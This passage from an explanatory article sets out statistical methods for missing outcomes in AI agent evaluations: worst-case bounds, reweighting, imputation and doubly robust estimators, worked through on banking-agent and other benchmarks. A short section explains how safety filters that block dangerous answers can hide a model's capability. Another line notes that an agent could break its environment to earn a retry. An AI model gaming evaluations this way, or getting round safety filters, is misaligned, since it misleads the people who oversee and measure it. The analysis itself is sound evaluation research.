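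*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to generalized accuracy, using regression models that also estimate each question's difficulty. These models can describe the variation between questions in more detail than a simple average, but they still require an assumption about unobserved results.

### Comparing two systems

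A comparison between systems A and B has two sets of missing outcomes. The result is least favorable to A if all of A's missing runs would have failed and all of B's would have succeeded, and most favorable if the reverse is true. When both systems have N scheduled runs, the difference between their scores lies between

(s_A − s_B − u_B) / N and (s_A + u_A − s_B) / N

where s_A and s_B count the known successes and u_A and u_B the missing outcomes. The width is the sum of the two missing shares, so a comparison is usually less certain than either score alone.

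System A is certain to be ahead on the schedule if s_A − s_B is greater than u_B, that is, if its lead in known successes exceeds the number of outcomes missing for B. This holds however many of A's own outcomes are missing, because the lower bound on A's score already counts them as failures.

Readers can also check whether the two systems' worst-case ranges overlap. If they do, some set of results for the missing runs would produce a tie or reverse the order; otherwise, none would. This is easier to interpret than overlap between confidence intervals, since two systems can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap a little.

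### Three versions of a banking agent

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) uses these bounds to compare three versions of an AI agent that serves customers of a simulated bank. Version A carries out any action that passes basic structural checks. Before an action changes the bank's records, Version B also asks the agent's underlying model, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, whether the evidence justifies it. Version C instead puts that question to a separate service that picks from a fixed list of verdicts. Each version had 270 scheduled runs, three for each of 90 tasks.

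| Version | Known successes | Missing outcomes | Range of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 121 | 10 | 44.8–48.5% |
| B | 81 | 7 | 30.0–32.6% |
| C | 70 | 7 | 25.9–28.5% |

Malformed responses and communication failures caused some of the missing results. C had 70 known successes and seven missing runs, so it could reach at most 77, fewer than the 81 already known for B. B could reach at most 88, below A's 121. The order A > B > C therefore holds for every possible set of missing results. B's lead over C is between (81 − 77)/270 = 1.48 and (88 − 70)/270 = 6.67 percentage points.

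The order is based on completed tasks, so it doesn't show which version is safest. Khatchadourian notes that a version that asks for permission may complete fewer tasks because it correctly stops an action, wrongly refuses one, or never gets a verdict.

Khatchadourian had planned a statistical test of C against B that required all three results from both versions on every task. The 14 missing outcomes were on 13 tasks, so Khatchadourian did not run it. On the other 77 tasks, C's average success rate was 3.03 points below B's, with a 95% bootstrap interval from −7.79 to +1.73. Unlike the worst-case bounds, that interval includes zero.

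The two results are compatible because they measure different kinds of uncertainty. Khatchadourian produced the bootstrap interval by repeatedly resampling the 77 complete tasks, with replacement, and recalculating the average difference each time. The interval shows how much the result depends on which tasks were in the set, and a different set of similar tasks could plausibly have put C level with B or slightly ahead. The worst-case bounds keep the tasks and the known results fixed and vary only the missing outcomes. If no outcomes had been missing, the bounds would have been a single number, but there would still have been a bootstrap interval, probably about as wide.

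They also cover different runs. Leaving out 13 tasks removes 78 runs of B and C, of which 64 had known results. The published figures imply the following split:

- On the 77 complete tasks, C had 7 fewer successes than B.
- On the 13 incomplete tasks, C had 4 fewer known successes than B. Depending on the missing outcomes, it could have finished anywhere from 11 behind to 3 ahead.
- Over all 90 tasks, C was therefore between 4 and 18 successes behind.

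The most that C could gain on the incomplete tasks is too little to make up its deficit on the others.

An interval for similar tasks has to account for uncertainty from both the missing results and the sampling of tasks. The bootstrap result implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. If each worst-case bound has roughly the same error, the Imbens–Manski method gives an interval for C minus B from about −10.7 to +2.5 points. B completed more of this schedule than C, but the study does not show whether it would do so on a new set of similar tasks.

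### When the order stays open

Khatchadourian also ran two smaller comparisons with one run per task. In the first, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced DeepSeek on 30 of the tasks, and the order A > B > C again held whatever the missing results might have been. In the second, on 60 tasks, the agent had to find the relevant bank documents with BM25, a standard keyword search method, instead of receiving them automatically. Far more outcomes were missing in that comparison, mostly because requests exceeded a size limit.

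| Version, with BM25 | Known successes | Missing outcomes | Possible successes out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 13 | 15–28 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 8–11 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 9–14 |

Version A still comes first, even though more than a fifth of its outcomes are missing, but its margin over C could be as small as one success. The order of B and C is undetermined. C has one more known success, but B has three missing outcomes and could finish ahead by 11 to 9. C could also finish ahead by 14 to 8. The difference, C minus B, is therefore between −3.33 and +10.00 points. On the 54 tasks where both have a result, C leads by 1.85 points, or one success.

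The evaluator can report a partial ranking here, with A first and the other two unresolved. *ParEvalLayer* recommends reporting unresolved comparisons separately from wrong ones. Otherwise, an accuracy figure that covers only the resolved comparisons can make an incomplete evaluation look complete.

### AGIBenchmark's rule for paired runs

*AGIBenchmark* specifies how its evaluators would bound scores and differences if any outcomes were missing. One comparison measures how well 15 models cope with a correction. Each model attempts each of the 24 tasks twice, once with the right information from the start and once with a mistake that the system corrects partway through. The evaluators subtract the first success rate from the second. For the lower bound, they would count a missing result as a failure if it came from a run with the correction, and as a success if it came from a run without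 it. For the upper bound, they would do the opposite. Each missing outcome would widen a model's range by 1/24, or 4.2 percentage points.

No outcomes were missing, so every range was a single number. Of the 360 pairs of runs, 52 succeeded without the correction and failed with it, while 20 did the reverse, a net loss of 32 successes. A missing outcome can change the net result by at most one, so the evaluators could have lost any 31 of the 720 outcomes and the bounds would still have shown that corrections lowered the total number of successes.

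Even a range of zero width depends on what the evaluators count as missing. Under their rules, a run that exhausts its budget is a failure, and 23 runs hit the output limit. For one model, 64 of 72 runs ended when it wrote a tool call in a format that the software running it did not recognize. The evaluators kept these runs' scores, which is reasonable if the estimand is the model's performance with that software. If the estimand were what the model could do with compatible software, those 64 outcomes would be missing, and the range for its 72 runs would be 89 points wide.

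The *AGIBenchmark* evaluators set only some of their rules in advance. They fixed the main score, the comparisons and the denominators on November 13, 2026, before any of the formal runs. The text with the bounds rule dates from November 24, after the study's coordinator had seen scores for two of the three groups of models. The timing made no difference here because the rule never had to be applied.

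### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Cochran's complaint that worst-case figures are too large to be useful is fair for many evaluations. Suppose a rival to the system in the invented evaluation passes 59 of the 100 tasks, fails 21 and also has 20 missing outcomes. The rival has five more known successes, but its full score could be anywhere from 15 points lower to 25 points higher than the other system's. With 20% of outcomes missing for each system, the bounds confirm a lead only if the known successes differ by more than 20% of the scheduled tasks, and competing frontier systems are often much closer than that.

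The ends of the range can also be implausible. For the score to be 54%, both missing short runs would have to be failures, although the system passed 34 of the 38 short runs that have scores. Most evaluators would consider this unlikely, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how the missing runs resemble the scored ones, which the evaluator should state and defend. Weak assumptions of this kind can narrow the range without reducing it to a single number.

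Kline and Tamer reply that an analyst who abandons a question because the data can't narrow the answer to a single number may understate what the data show. Manski adds that bounds give people with different beliefs something to agree on. Readers of the banking study may disagree about whether the missing runs were unusually hard or lost by chance, but they all have to accept that B completed more of the scheduled runs than C.

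The bounds settle a question when the answer is the same at both ends of the range. This usually happens when few outcomes are missing and the gap between systems is large. In another part of the banking study, Khatchadourian asked the B and C judges for 324 verdicts each on invented cases with a known correct answer. B has 8 missing verdicts and C has 3, so B's accuracy is 80.6–83.0% and C's is 54.0–54.9%. B's lowest possible accuracy is far above C's highest, so B was more accurate whatever the missing verdicts would have been. The same rule applies to a fixed threshold. The invented system certainly passed more than half of its schedule, but whether it passed 70% is unknown.

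The bounds don't settle a question when the systems' scores are close, or when the missing results are mainly from the tasks that the question is about. In the invented evaluation, the overall range is 20 points wide, but the range for long tasks is 50 points wide, so a narrow overall range doesn't guarantee a narrow range for a particular group of tasks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions* (2026), which replays completed benchmarks as if they had stopped early, warns that a partial score can be close to the final one and still omit a group of tasks that would change which system wins.

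When the range is too wide, the formulas also show how much more data the evaluator would need. Each outcome recovered in the invented evaluation narrows the range by one point, whether it is a pass or a failure. In the BM25 comparison, C's lowest possible total is 9 and B's highest is 11, so three results in C's favor (successes for C, failures for B, or a mixture) would guarantee that C is ahead. Putting B ahead would require seven of the eight missing results to be in B's favor.

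## How the reason for a loss can depend on capability

If the worst-case range is too wide, an evaluator can look into what stopped the missing runs. Dropping those runs makes the system look better than it is if most of them would have failed, and worse if most would have succeeded. Most causes can have either effect, depending on the system and the task.

The timing of a failure helps show whether it depended on the agent's capability. A fault before the agent's first action can't depend on how well the agent was doing, although it may depend on the task, since complicated environments have more ways to break during setup. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on operating and repairing computer infrastructure, retries attempts that fail during setup instead of scoring them. Once the agent can act, the benchmark scores every attempt, because otherwise an agent could earn a retry by breaking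 its environment. An agent that disables its own network connection therefore fails any checks that need the connection. If the damage stops the scoring code from running, the benchmark gives the attempt a zero and reports it separately.

### Provider outages

A run ends if the provider fails to respond and the harness stops retrying. Longer runs are more likely to end this way because they make more calls. If one call in 1,000 still fails after all retries, a run of 100 calls has about a 10% chance of ending early, and a run of 300 calls has about a 26% chance.

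Suppose outages strike calls at random, any run they hit goes unscored, and an agent succeeds at a task half the time. If its successful attempts take 300 calls because it tests its work carefully, and it gives up after 100 calls when it fails, the success rate among scored runs will be about 45%. If its successes instead take 100 calls and its failures take 300, because it repeats the same steps when it is stuck, the rate will be 55%.

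Interruptions can also affect some systems much more than others. Four of the agents in *Accelerate Bench* have one scored run for each of its 32 tasks. For Kimi K3, 16 of those runs continued interrupted ones, compared with one for GLM-5.3 and none for the other two agents. If the evaluators had dropped interrupted runs, Kimi K3 would have had scores for only half the tasks.

To judge the direction of the bias, the evaluator needs the error code and time of each failed call, and the number of calls the agent had already made. If many runs using the same provider failed at the same moment, the cause was probably an outage rather than something the agent did. The evaluator can then check whether passed or failed runs of the same task took more calls. If passed runs took more, outages probably removed more successes than failures.

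### Memory and disk limits

Agents usually work in a container, an isolated environment with fixed limits on memory and disk space. A run can crash when the agent's programs exceed those limits. The best evidence on these crashes is Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic was running Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google's Kubernetes service when it noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability.

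Anthropic's setup guaranteed each task the memory and processing power that Terminal-Bench specifies, but killed any container that exceeded that amount, even for a moment. The official leaderboard used a hosting service that let containers exceed it briefly. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

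| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The specified amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | About 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the allowance prevented about two-thirds of the errors but hardly affected the success rate. According to *Quantifying infrastructure noise*, most of the runs that crashed under the strict setting would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on its way to a correct solution. Dropping such runs inflates the score. If a system passed 60% of its scored runs and the missing 5.8% of runs would all have failed, its score across all scheduled runs would be 56.5%. That 3.5-point difference is as large as many gaps between neighboring systems on a leaderboard.

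Removing the limit altogether cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. Runs saved from errors can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise, so the rest must come from fewer ordinary failures. With more memory, agents could install large software packages and run demanding tests. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, for example, some AI models begin by installing the standard Python data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The limit therefore affects which approaches work, so an evaluator who raises it to prevent crashes may also change what the evaluation measures.

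The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and varied the memory available. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the usual amount.

A correct solution can sometimes exceed a task's resource limits. When Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found tasks whose known-correct solution or test code reached the memory or disk limit. Task contributors had set the limits based on their own usage, sometimes with too little to spare. On such a task, a run that takes the right approach may crash, while one that does very little finishes normally and fails, so the scored runs understate the agent's ability. In the revised benchmark, the limits are at least 1.5 times what the known-correct solution and tests need.

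*Accelerate Bench* identifies memory crashes by exit code 137, which means something forcibly killed the process. Running out of memory is a common cause, but an evaluator's own software can also kill a process this way, so the log should include the container's record of why it stopped and its peak memory use. A full disk is easier to miss, because the agent may see an error message, carry on and fail. The best way to test the direction of the bias is to rerun the crashed tasks with more memory or disk space and count how many succeed, though the extra resources may also make the tasks easier.

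### Context and request-size limits

A model's context window limits how much text it can process at once. Providers and harnesses may also limit the size of a single request. Harnesses typically resend the conversation so far with every call, so requests grow as the agent works, and long documents or program outputs make them grow faster.

In Khatchadourian's banking study, the software rejected any request to the agent's model larger than 500,000 bytes, which left the run's outcome unknown. This limit caused 18 of the 21 missing outcomes in the BM25 comparison. Outcomes were missing for 12% of runs in that comparison and 3% in the main comparison.

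The losses were also uneven, with 13 of the 21 missing outcomes coming from version A, which had no judge to approve its actions. Only three of the 21 had causes other than the size limit, so at least 10 of A's 60 runs hit that limit, compared with at most three of B's and five of C's. This is possibly because B and C ended a run after the judge's step had turned down three proposed actions, which stopped some conversations before they grew too long. If so, a run that B or C would have cut short and scored as a failure could have become a missing outcome in A.

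Another size limit in the same study produced scored failures instead of missing outcomes. If the input for a judge exceeded 90,000 bytes, the software withheld the proposed action without sending the input to the judge. In the main comparison, this happened to 259 of the 916 actions that B's judge should have checked and 222 of the 864 that C's should have. In 67 of B's runs and 57 of C's, this limit caused all three of the refusals that ended the run. Nearly all of these runs have scores, since only seven outcomes are missing for each version. Some might have succeeded with a higher limit, but a table of missing outcomes would not show that.

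Across a mix of tasks, size limits are likely to remove more of the long and difficult ones, so dropping the lost runs tends to inflate the score. Within a single task, the direction of the bias is less clear, because an agent may have a long history from completing many necessary steps or from repeating the same search twenty times. Evaluators should log the size of each request and how much of the task the agent had completed when it hit the limit.

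### Output limits

Developers and evaluators also limit the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, that a model can produce in one response. The limit often includes the reasoning a model does before it answers, so a model can reach the limit without answering.

Khatchadourian's study gives an example from a test based on a single banking task. The judges for B and C each decided 120 times whether to let a customer use a tool for making referrals. The offer had an expiry date. In a third of the requests, the judge could see that the date had passed and should have blocked the action. In another third, the current date was missing and the judge should have asked for a review. In the rest, the current date was before expiry, but other conditions were uncertain, so there was no settled right answer.

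Judge C answered every time. Judge B failed to answer 22 times, and in every case it had reached its limit of 4,096 tokens. It spent the whole allowance on reasoning in 21 cases and broke off partway through its answer in the other. Five of the failures were on requests with a date before expiry. The other results for judge B were:

| Date shown | Right answer | Right | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
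| After expiry | Block | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| None | Review | 3 | 20 | 17 |

Without the missing decisions, judge B is right on 43 of 63 requests, or 68%. That figure is probably too high, because all 17 missing decisions are from the harder group, the requests without a date. If judge B were right on those 17 at the same rate as on the other requests without a date (3 out of 23), its score on all 80 requests would be about 57%.

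But the 17 missing decisions may not resemble the other 23. Judge B may have reasoned for so long because it had detected that the date was missing. If so, it might have reached the right answer more often with a higher limit. The worst-case range for the 80 requests is 54–75%.

Khatchadourian treats output limits differently in the main banking comparison, where a run counts as a failure if the agent's model reaches its limit without producing anything usable. The same rule applies to the model that plays the customer, so the agent can fail because the simulated customer ran out of tokens. Evaluators should therefore record which model hit the limit, how many tokens it spent on reasoning, and whether its text had become repetitive. Endless repetition suggests that the model was stuck, whereas steady progress on a hard problem suggests that a higher limit might have helped.

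Output limits remain a problem in newer benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents so much time and memory that most of the remaining errors are refusals or responses that exceed the output limit. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 exceeded the limit particularly often. A setting that allows responses of up to 128,000 tokens might have helped, but the evaluators had not turned it on.

### Safety filters and refusals

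A safety filter is separate software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block a response. A model may also refuse a request itself. Both can make a dangerous model look less capable than it is, because the filter is most likely to block an answer that would help someone cause harm.

Suppose evaluators ask an older and a newer model the same 100 questions about making a weapon, and a filter blocks only correct answers. The newer model gives more detail, so the filter blocks more of its answers.

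| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the filter | 40 | 60 |
| Answers the filter stops | 10 | 40 |
| Correct answers among those scored | 30 of 90 | 20 of 60 |
| Complete-case score | 33% | 33% |
| Worst-case range | 30–40% | 20–60% |

The complete-case scores are identical, although the newer model knows much more. If the evaluators count blocked answers as failures, the newer model looks less capable, at 20% compared with 30%. Neither scoring method shows what the newer model could do if someone bypassed the filter.

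Filters can also stop runs that would have failed. An agent that can't solve a security task may try one well-known attack after another, and each attempt could trigger the filter. A stronger agent might find the solution quickly and never trigger it. Other filters react mainly to a task's subject, as seems to have happened in the three blocked runs of Claude Opus 5.5 in *Accelerate Bench*. If a filter blocks every attempt at a task because of the task's subject, the loss doesn't depend on how well the agent was doing. The evaluator has no results for that task and has to judge whether the blocked tasks are harder or easier than the rest.

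Repeating the task helps to distinguish these cases. If the filter stops every attempt at about the same point, it is probably reacting to the subject or the instructions. If it stops only some attempts, the evaluator should compare what the agent wrote in those with what it wrote in the others. The log needs to show whether the filter or the model stopped the run, and keep any text written before then so that experts can grade it. A second set of runs with the filter off would give the strongest evidence, but outside evaluators can do this only if the developer gives them access.

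A model's refusal can be harder to spot than a filter's intervention, because the run may end normally and the scoring code may record a plain failure. The opposite mistake is possible in tests where the right behavior is to do nothing, because a crashed run can look like a cautious agent. To avoid this, *From Evidence to Action* never counts an unscored run as a refusal or as a correct decision not to act.

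Benchmark maintainers sometimes remove the affected tasks, which changes the estimand. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks because of refusals.

### Spending caps

Evaluators may also stop a run when it reaches a cap on money, tokens or turns. Such a cap often stops weak agents that repeat failed actions, so excluding capped runs would make those agents look better than they are. *From Evidence to Action* and *AGIBenchmark* avoid this by counting capped runs as failures, but that can underrate a system that would have succeeded under a higher cap. In the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A cap that Opus 5 seldom reached could stop many of Sonnet 5's runs, including some that would have succeeded.

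The harness can also cause heavy spending. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For the same model, switching harnesses changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed the pass rate by at most 8 percentage points. How runs typically failed also depended more on the harness than on the model. OpenHands-SDK runs tended to reach the turn limit, while OpenCode runs tended to idle until time ran out. A shared spending cap could therefore remove far more runs from one harness than from another that solves about as many tasks.

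Token counts alone don't show which runs were failing. Zhang and colleagues note that high token use can include repeated failed actions, and low use can mean a run ended too early. Evaluators need to see what the agent was doing when it reached the cap and, if possible, let a random sample of capped runs continue with a larger budget.

Evaluators should also check that the spending cap worked as intended. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes measurement errors on two leaderboards that looked like ordinary results, including a cost the software counted twice. If a harness used a double-counted cost to enforce its cap, it could stop runs well short of their real budget, and the log would wrongly show that the agent had spent it all. Comparing the log with the provider's bill would reveal the error.

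A cap on the whole evaluation instead leaves the last runs in the queue unstarted. If the evaluator randomized the order of the runs, the unstarted ones should be much like the rest. If the short tasks come first, the missing runs will mostly be long ones, and dropping them will probably inflate the score. *AGIBenchmark* records runs that never started separately from those that the infrastructure stopped, so readers can tell them apart.

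### Likely direction by cause

The table gives the likely effect of dropping the lost runs from the score, before the evaluator has looked at the logs.

| Cause | Likely direction of bias | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | Too low if successful runs are longer than failed ones; too high if agents work longest when stuck | Error codes and times; number of calls in passed, failed and interrupted runs of the same task |
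| Memory or disk limit | Too high if most crashed runs were going nowhere, as under Anthropic's strict setting; too low if correct solutions need the most resources | Reason the container stopped; peak use; needs of a known-correct solution; reruns with a higher limit |
| Context or request-size limit | Too high across mixed tasks, because long tasks hit the limit more often; unclear within one task | Size of each request; steps completed before the limit |
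| Output limit | Too high if hard questions take the most reasoning; too low if longer reasoning leads to better answers | Which model hit the limit; tokens spent on reasoning; reruns with a higher limit |
| Safety filter or refusal | Too low for dangerous skills if the filter stops good answers; unclear if it reacts to the subject | Whether the filter or the model stopped the run; text produced beforehand; repeated attempts; runs with the filter off |
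| Spending cap on each run | Too high if agents spend most when stuck; too low for systems that succeed slowly | Spending checked against the bill; last actions before the cap; a sample of runs continued beyond it |
| Spending cap on the whole evaluation | Little bias if the order was random; too high if cheap tasks came first | The planned order and a list of runs that never started |

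## When missing at random is a defensible assumption

After studying the logs, an evaluator may conclude that, among tasks of the same length, the runs that crashed were as likely to succeed as the runs that finished. This is the missing-at-random assumption, with task length as the recorded feature. The evaluator can then apply the success rate of each length group's scored runs to its crashed runs, which reduces the 54–74% range to a single number.

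### Reweighting by task length

In the invented evaluation, the evaluator applies each group's observed success rate to all of its scheduled runs:

- Short tasks: 40 × 34/38 = 35.8 expected passes
- Medium tasks: 40 × 18/32 = 22.5
- Long tasks: 20 × 2/10 = 4.0

The total is 62.3 passes out of 100, compared with a complete-case score of 67.5%. The complete-case score gives long tasks too little weight. Reweighting moves 7.5% of the total weight from short tasks, which have an 89% success rate, to long tasks, which have a 20% success rate, and this lowers the score by 5.2 points. The complete-case score implies that 13.5 of the 20 missing runs would have passed, while the reweighted score implies 8.3.

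For each group x, let N_x be the number of scheduled runs, n_x the number scored and s_x the number passed, with N the total number of scheduled runs. The stratified estimate is

Σ_x (N_x / N) × (s_x / n_x)

Evaluators can also weight individual runs. If π(X) is the chance that a run with features X gets a score, the inverse-probability estimate is

(1/N) × Σ_i R_i Y_i / π(X_i)

Half of the long runs have scores, so each scored long run counts twice, once for itself and once for a missing run. Each scored medium run counts 1.25 times and each scored short run 1.05 times. The sum is again 62.3. The two methods must give the same result here because dividing s_x by n_x/N_x is the same as multiplying N_x by s_x/n_x. Their results can differ when evaluators use separate regression models to estimate the success rates and the chances of being scored.

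### Multiple imputation

The 62.3% figure doesn't show how uncertain it is. Only ten long runs have scores, and a system that passes 2 out of 10 could easily have a true success rate of 10% or 40%. Multiple imputation accounts for this by filling in the missing results many times:

1. For each task length, draw a plausible success rate, given the scored runs.
2. Use the drawn rates to simulate a pass or failure for each of the 20 missing runs.
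3. Calculate the score on the completed table.
4. Repeat these steps hundreds of times and look at how much the score varies.

If every success rate is equally plausible before the evaluation, the scores average 62.7%, and about 95% of them lie between 58% and 67%. The average is slightly above 62.3% because this assumption pulls each group's rate toward 50%. The 58–67% range applies only to the 100 scheduled runs. For a larger population of similar tasks, the evaluator also has to add sampling error, which widens the range to about 52–73%.

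In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) use a similar method to evaluate classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) when some correct labels are missing. A calibrated model estimates probabilities for each missing label. Their algorithm draws labels from those probabilities, recalculates the classifier's accuracy or another metric, and repeats. They prefer the resulting distribution of results to best- and worst-case bounds, which they consider too loose for practical use.

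The basic algorithm takes the probabilities as given. In the invented evaluation, treating the 20% success rate on long tasks as exact would shrink the range for the 100 runs from 58–67% to about 59–66%. Dervovic and Cashmore found that their distributions were generally accurate even when a label's value affected whether it was missing. This is encouraging for data like theirs, but it isn't guaranteed for other data.

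### The doubly robust estimator

An evaluator may want to adjust for the harness, the provider and the hour of the run as well as task length. That would split 100 runs into groups too small to use, so the evaluator needs regression models, and those can be wrong. The doubly robust estimator combines two models and gives the right answer in large samples if either is correct. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, study it for human ratings of AI responses, where many users don't leave a rating. Applied to agent runs, it has four steps:

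1. Predict the chance of success μ(X) for every scheduled run, including those with scores.
2. Estimate the chance π(X) that each run gets a score.
3. For each scored run, subtract the prediction from the result and divide the difference by π(X), so that errors count for more on the kinds of runs that often go missing.
4. Add up these corrections, divide by the number of scheduled runs, and add the result to the average prediction.

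As a formula, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ_i [ μ(X_i) + R_i (Y_i − μ(X_i)) / π(X_i) ]

Suppose the first model ignores task length and predicts a 67.5% chance of success for every run. Under the missing-at-random assumption, this is too high on average. The scored short runs did better than predicted, and their weighted errors add 8.8 passes. The medium runs subtract 4.5 and the long runs subtract 9.5. The net correction of −5.2 passes out of 100 brings the estimate back to 62.3%.

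| Predicted success | Estimated chance of a score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Varies by length | Varies by length | 62.3% |
| Same for every run | Varies by length | 62.3% |
| Varies by length | Same for every run | 62.3% |
| Same for every run | Same for every run | 67.5% |

The method protects against errors in the two models but not against a false missing-at-random assumption. If successful long runs crash more often than failed ones, every estimate in the table may be wrong.

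Zeng and colleagues also show how to calculate the uncertainty when results come in clusters, such as several ratings from the same user. In agent evaluations, repeated runs of a task form a cluster because they share its difficulty. Three runs on each of 100 tasks therefore usually contain less information than one run on each of 300 tasks. The solution is to add up the formula's terms within each cluster and then estimate how much the totals vary.

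The researchers tested the method on OpenAssistant, a collection of 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversations with human ratings for qualities such as humor and toxicity. They hid some ratings using a rule based on each message's content, language and role in the conversation. The average of the remaining ratings was biased, and its confidence interval did not contain the true average. The doubly robust estimates were closer. For humor, the interval that treated messages as independent still did not contain the true average, but the one that allowed for clusters did. The researchers' rule ensured that the ratings were missing at random, so the test shows that the method works when the assumption is true, but not whether the assumption holds for ratings that real users skip.

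### Positivity

All of these methods need some scored runs of every kind on the schedule. Statisticians call this condition positivity:

P(R = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x on the schedule

If a group has no scored runs, the stratified formula divides by zero. A regression model will still produce a number for that group, but only by extrapolating from other groups.

Estimates are also fragile when a group has very few scored runs. If only one of the 20 long runs had a score, it would count 20 times, and whether it passed would change the overall estimate by 20 points. Zeng and colleagues note that the doubly robust estimator can be unstable when the chance of being scored is close to zero, and suggest that other weighting methods may be more stable.

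Positivity can fail even when the overall loss rate is low. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) asked 18 models for ten responses to each of 112 writing prompts, to measure how repetitive the models' prose is. Of the 20,160 responses, 232 (1.15%) are missing. But the published counts imply that 210 of these come from 21 combinations of model and prompt that have no responses at all. If each response had gone missing independently, even one empty combination would have been extremely unlikely. For those 21 combinations, no other responses from the same model to the same prompt can stand in for the missing ones. Roongta and colleagues recommend that future evaluations collect the same number of responses from every model or include the missing data in the uncertainty estimate.

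Sometimes an evaluation has no results at all for a model. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether language models can use knowledge of their own abilities to make better decisions, but it left out Qwen3 235B because every request to that model failed. Reweighting the other models' results could not have produced a score for it.

Adjusting for more features can make the missing-at-random assumption more believable, but it makes positivity harder to satisfy. Suppose half of the 40 medium tasks in the invented evaluation need a lot of memory, and all eight missing medium runs are among them:

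| Medium tasks | Scheduled | Scored | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low memory | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| High memory | 20 | 12 | 4 |

The expected number of passes on medium tasks falls from 22.5 to 20.7, and the overall estimate falls from 62.3% to 60.5%. The evaluator now assumes the missing high-memory runs resemble the scored high-memory runs, which is more plausible than assuming they resemble medium runs in general. Splitting the runs further by provider and time of day might leave some groups with no scored runs.

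### What makes the assumption credible

The best reason to believe that outcomes are missing at random is that the evaluator chose at random which tasks to run. If the budget covers only 30 of 100 tasks and the evaluator picks them at random, the other 70 outcomes are missing for a reason unrelated to how the system would have done. Some tasks can be more likely to be picked than others, as long as every task has a chance and the evaluator records that chance. The evaluator then knows π(X) and doesn't have to estimate it.

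*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses the results of about 4,400 models on 21,600 questions, and chance determines which results are missing in two ways. To test how well their method handles gaps in past results, the experimenters kept the full results of some randomly chosen models and hid each remaining result with the same probability. The methods they compared it with took questions in a fixed order and scored each one with a set probability.

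A known rule for choosing tasks makes the assumption credible only for the outcomes that the rule leaves out. If four of the 30 chosen tasks crash, their missing outcomes need a separate explanation. The rule must also give every kind of task a chance of being chosen. A rule to run only the 30 cheapest tasks is clear, but it leaves no scored runs among the expensive ones.

The next best reason is that the loss happened before the agent started work. Such a loss may still depend on the task. If the environments that break during setup also contain harder problems, adjusting for length is not enough, and the evaluator has to compare missing runs with scored runs of the same task. This requires at least one scored run of every task, which is one reason to schedule several runs of each.

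The assumption is weakest when the loss of a result could depend on what the agent did, as with memory crashes, output limits and safety filters. An outage in the middle of a run is an intermediate case, because outages occur at random times but are more likely to interrupt long runs.

### Checks that can count against it

Evaluators can look for patterns that would make the assumption doubtful, most simply by comparing loss rates between groups. In Wang's benchmark, software failed to extract an answer from 5.9% of responses overall, but the rate ranged from 0 to 16% across groups. Differences that large are strong evidence that the losses weren't completely random, though they could still be random within each group.

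Loss rates by model are more informative. If one agent loses 40% of its long runs and another loses 2% on the same tasks and servers, the losses probably depend on something the agents do. An agent's behavior also varies from run to run, so the runs it loses may differ from the ones it finishes.

A cluster of losses across all agents at one time of day suggests an outage, which can support the assumption that results are missing at random. Losses spread evenly over a week suggest a cause within the runs themselves.

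When each task has several runs, the evaluator can also compare tasks that lost a run with tasks of the same length that lost none. If the system does worse on the first group's remaining runs, the missing runs were probably on harder tasks, and adjusting for length alone will give too high a score.

Kearns's (2025) thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzes scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. Of the leaderboard's 4,576 models, 181 lacked complete results. Kearns found no relationship between the gaps and a model's size, publication date or overall performance, and on that basis dropped all 181.

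Dropping the incomplete models was reasonable for a study of broad patterns across thousands of models. Only 4% were incomplete, so dropping them could change the overall average by at most 4 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The real effect was probably far smaller. With 181 models in the smaller group, a comparison would probably detect a gap in average performance of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even a gap that large would shift the overall average by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

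For other questions, the same check would be much less reassuring. The best model on a particular task could be among the 181, even if they are a small share of the total. The leaderboard also covers 64 model architectures, and the gaps could be concentrated in a few of them even if they show no pattern by size, date or performance.

No check on the recorded data can prove that outcomes are missing at random, because a proof would require the results of the missing runs. Dervovic and Cashmore similarly note that it is difficult to tell the three classes of missingness apart without access to the process that produced the data. Evidence for the assumption therefore has to come from how the evaluation ran.

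### Simulations of all three classes

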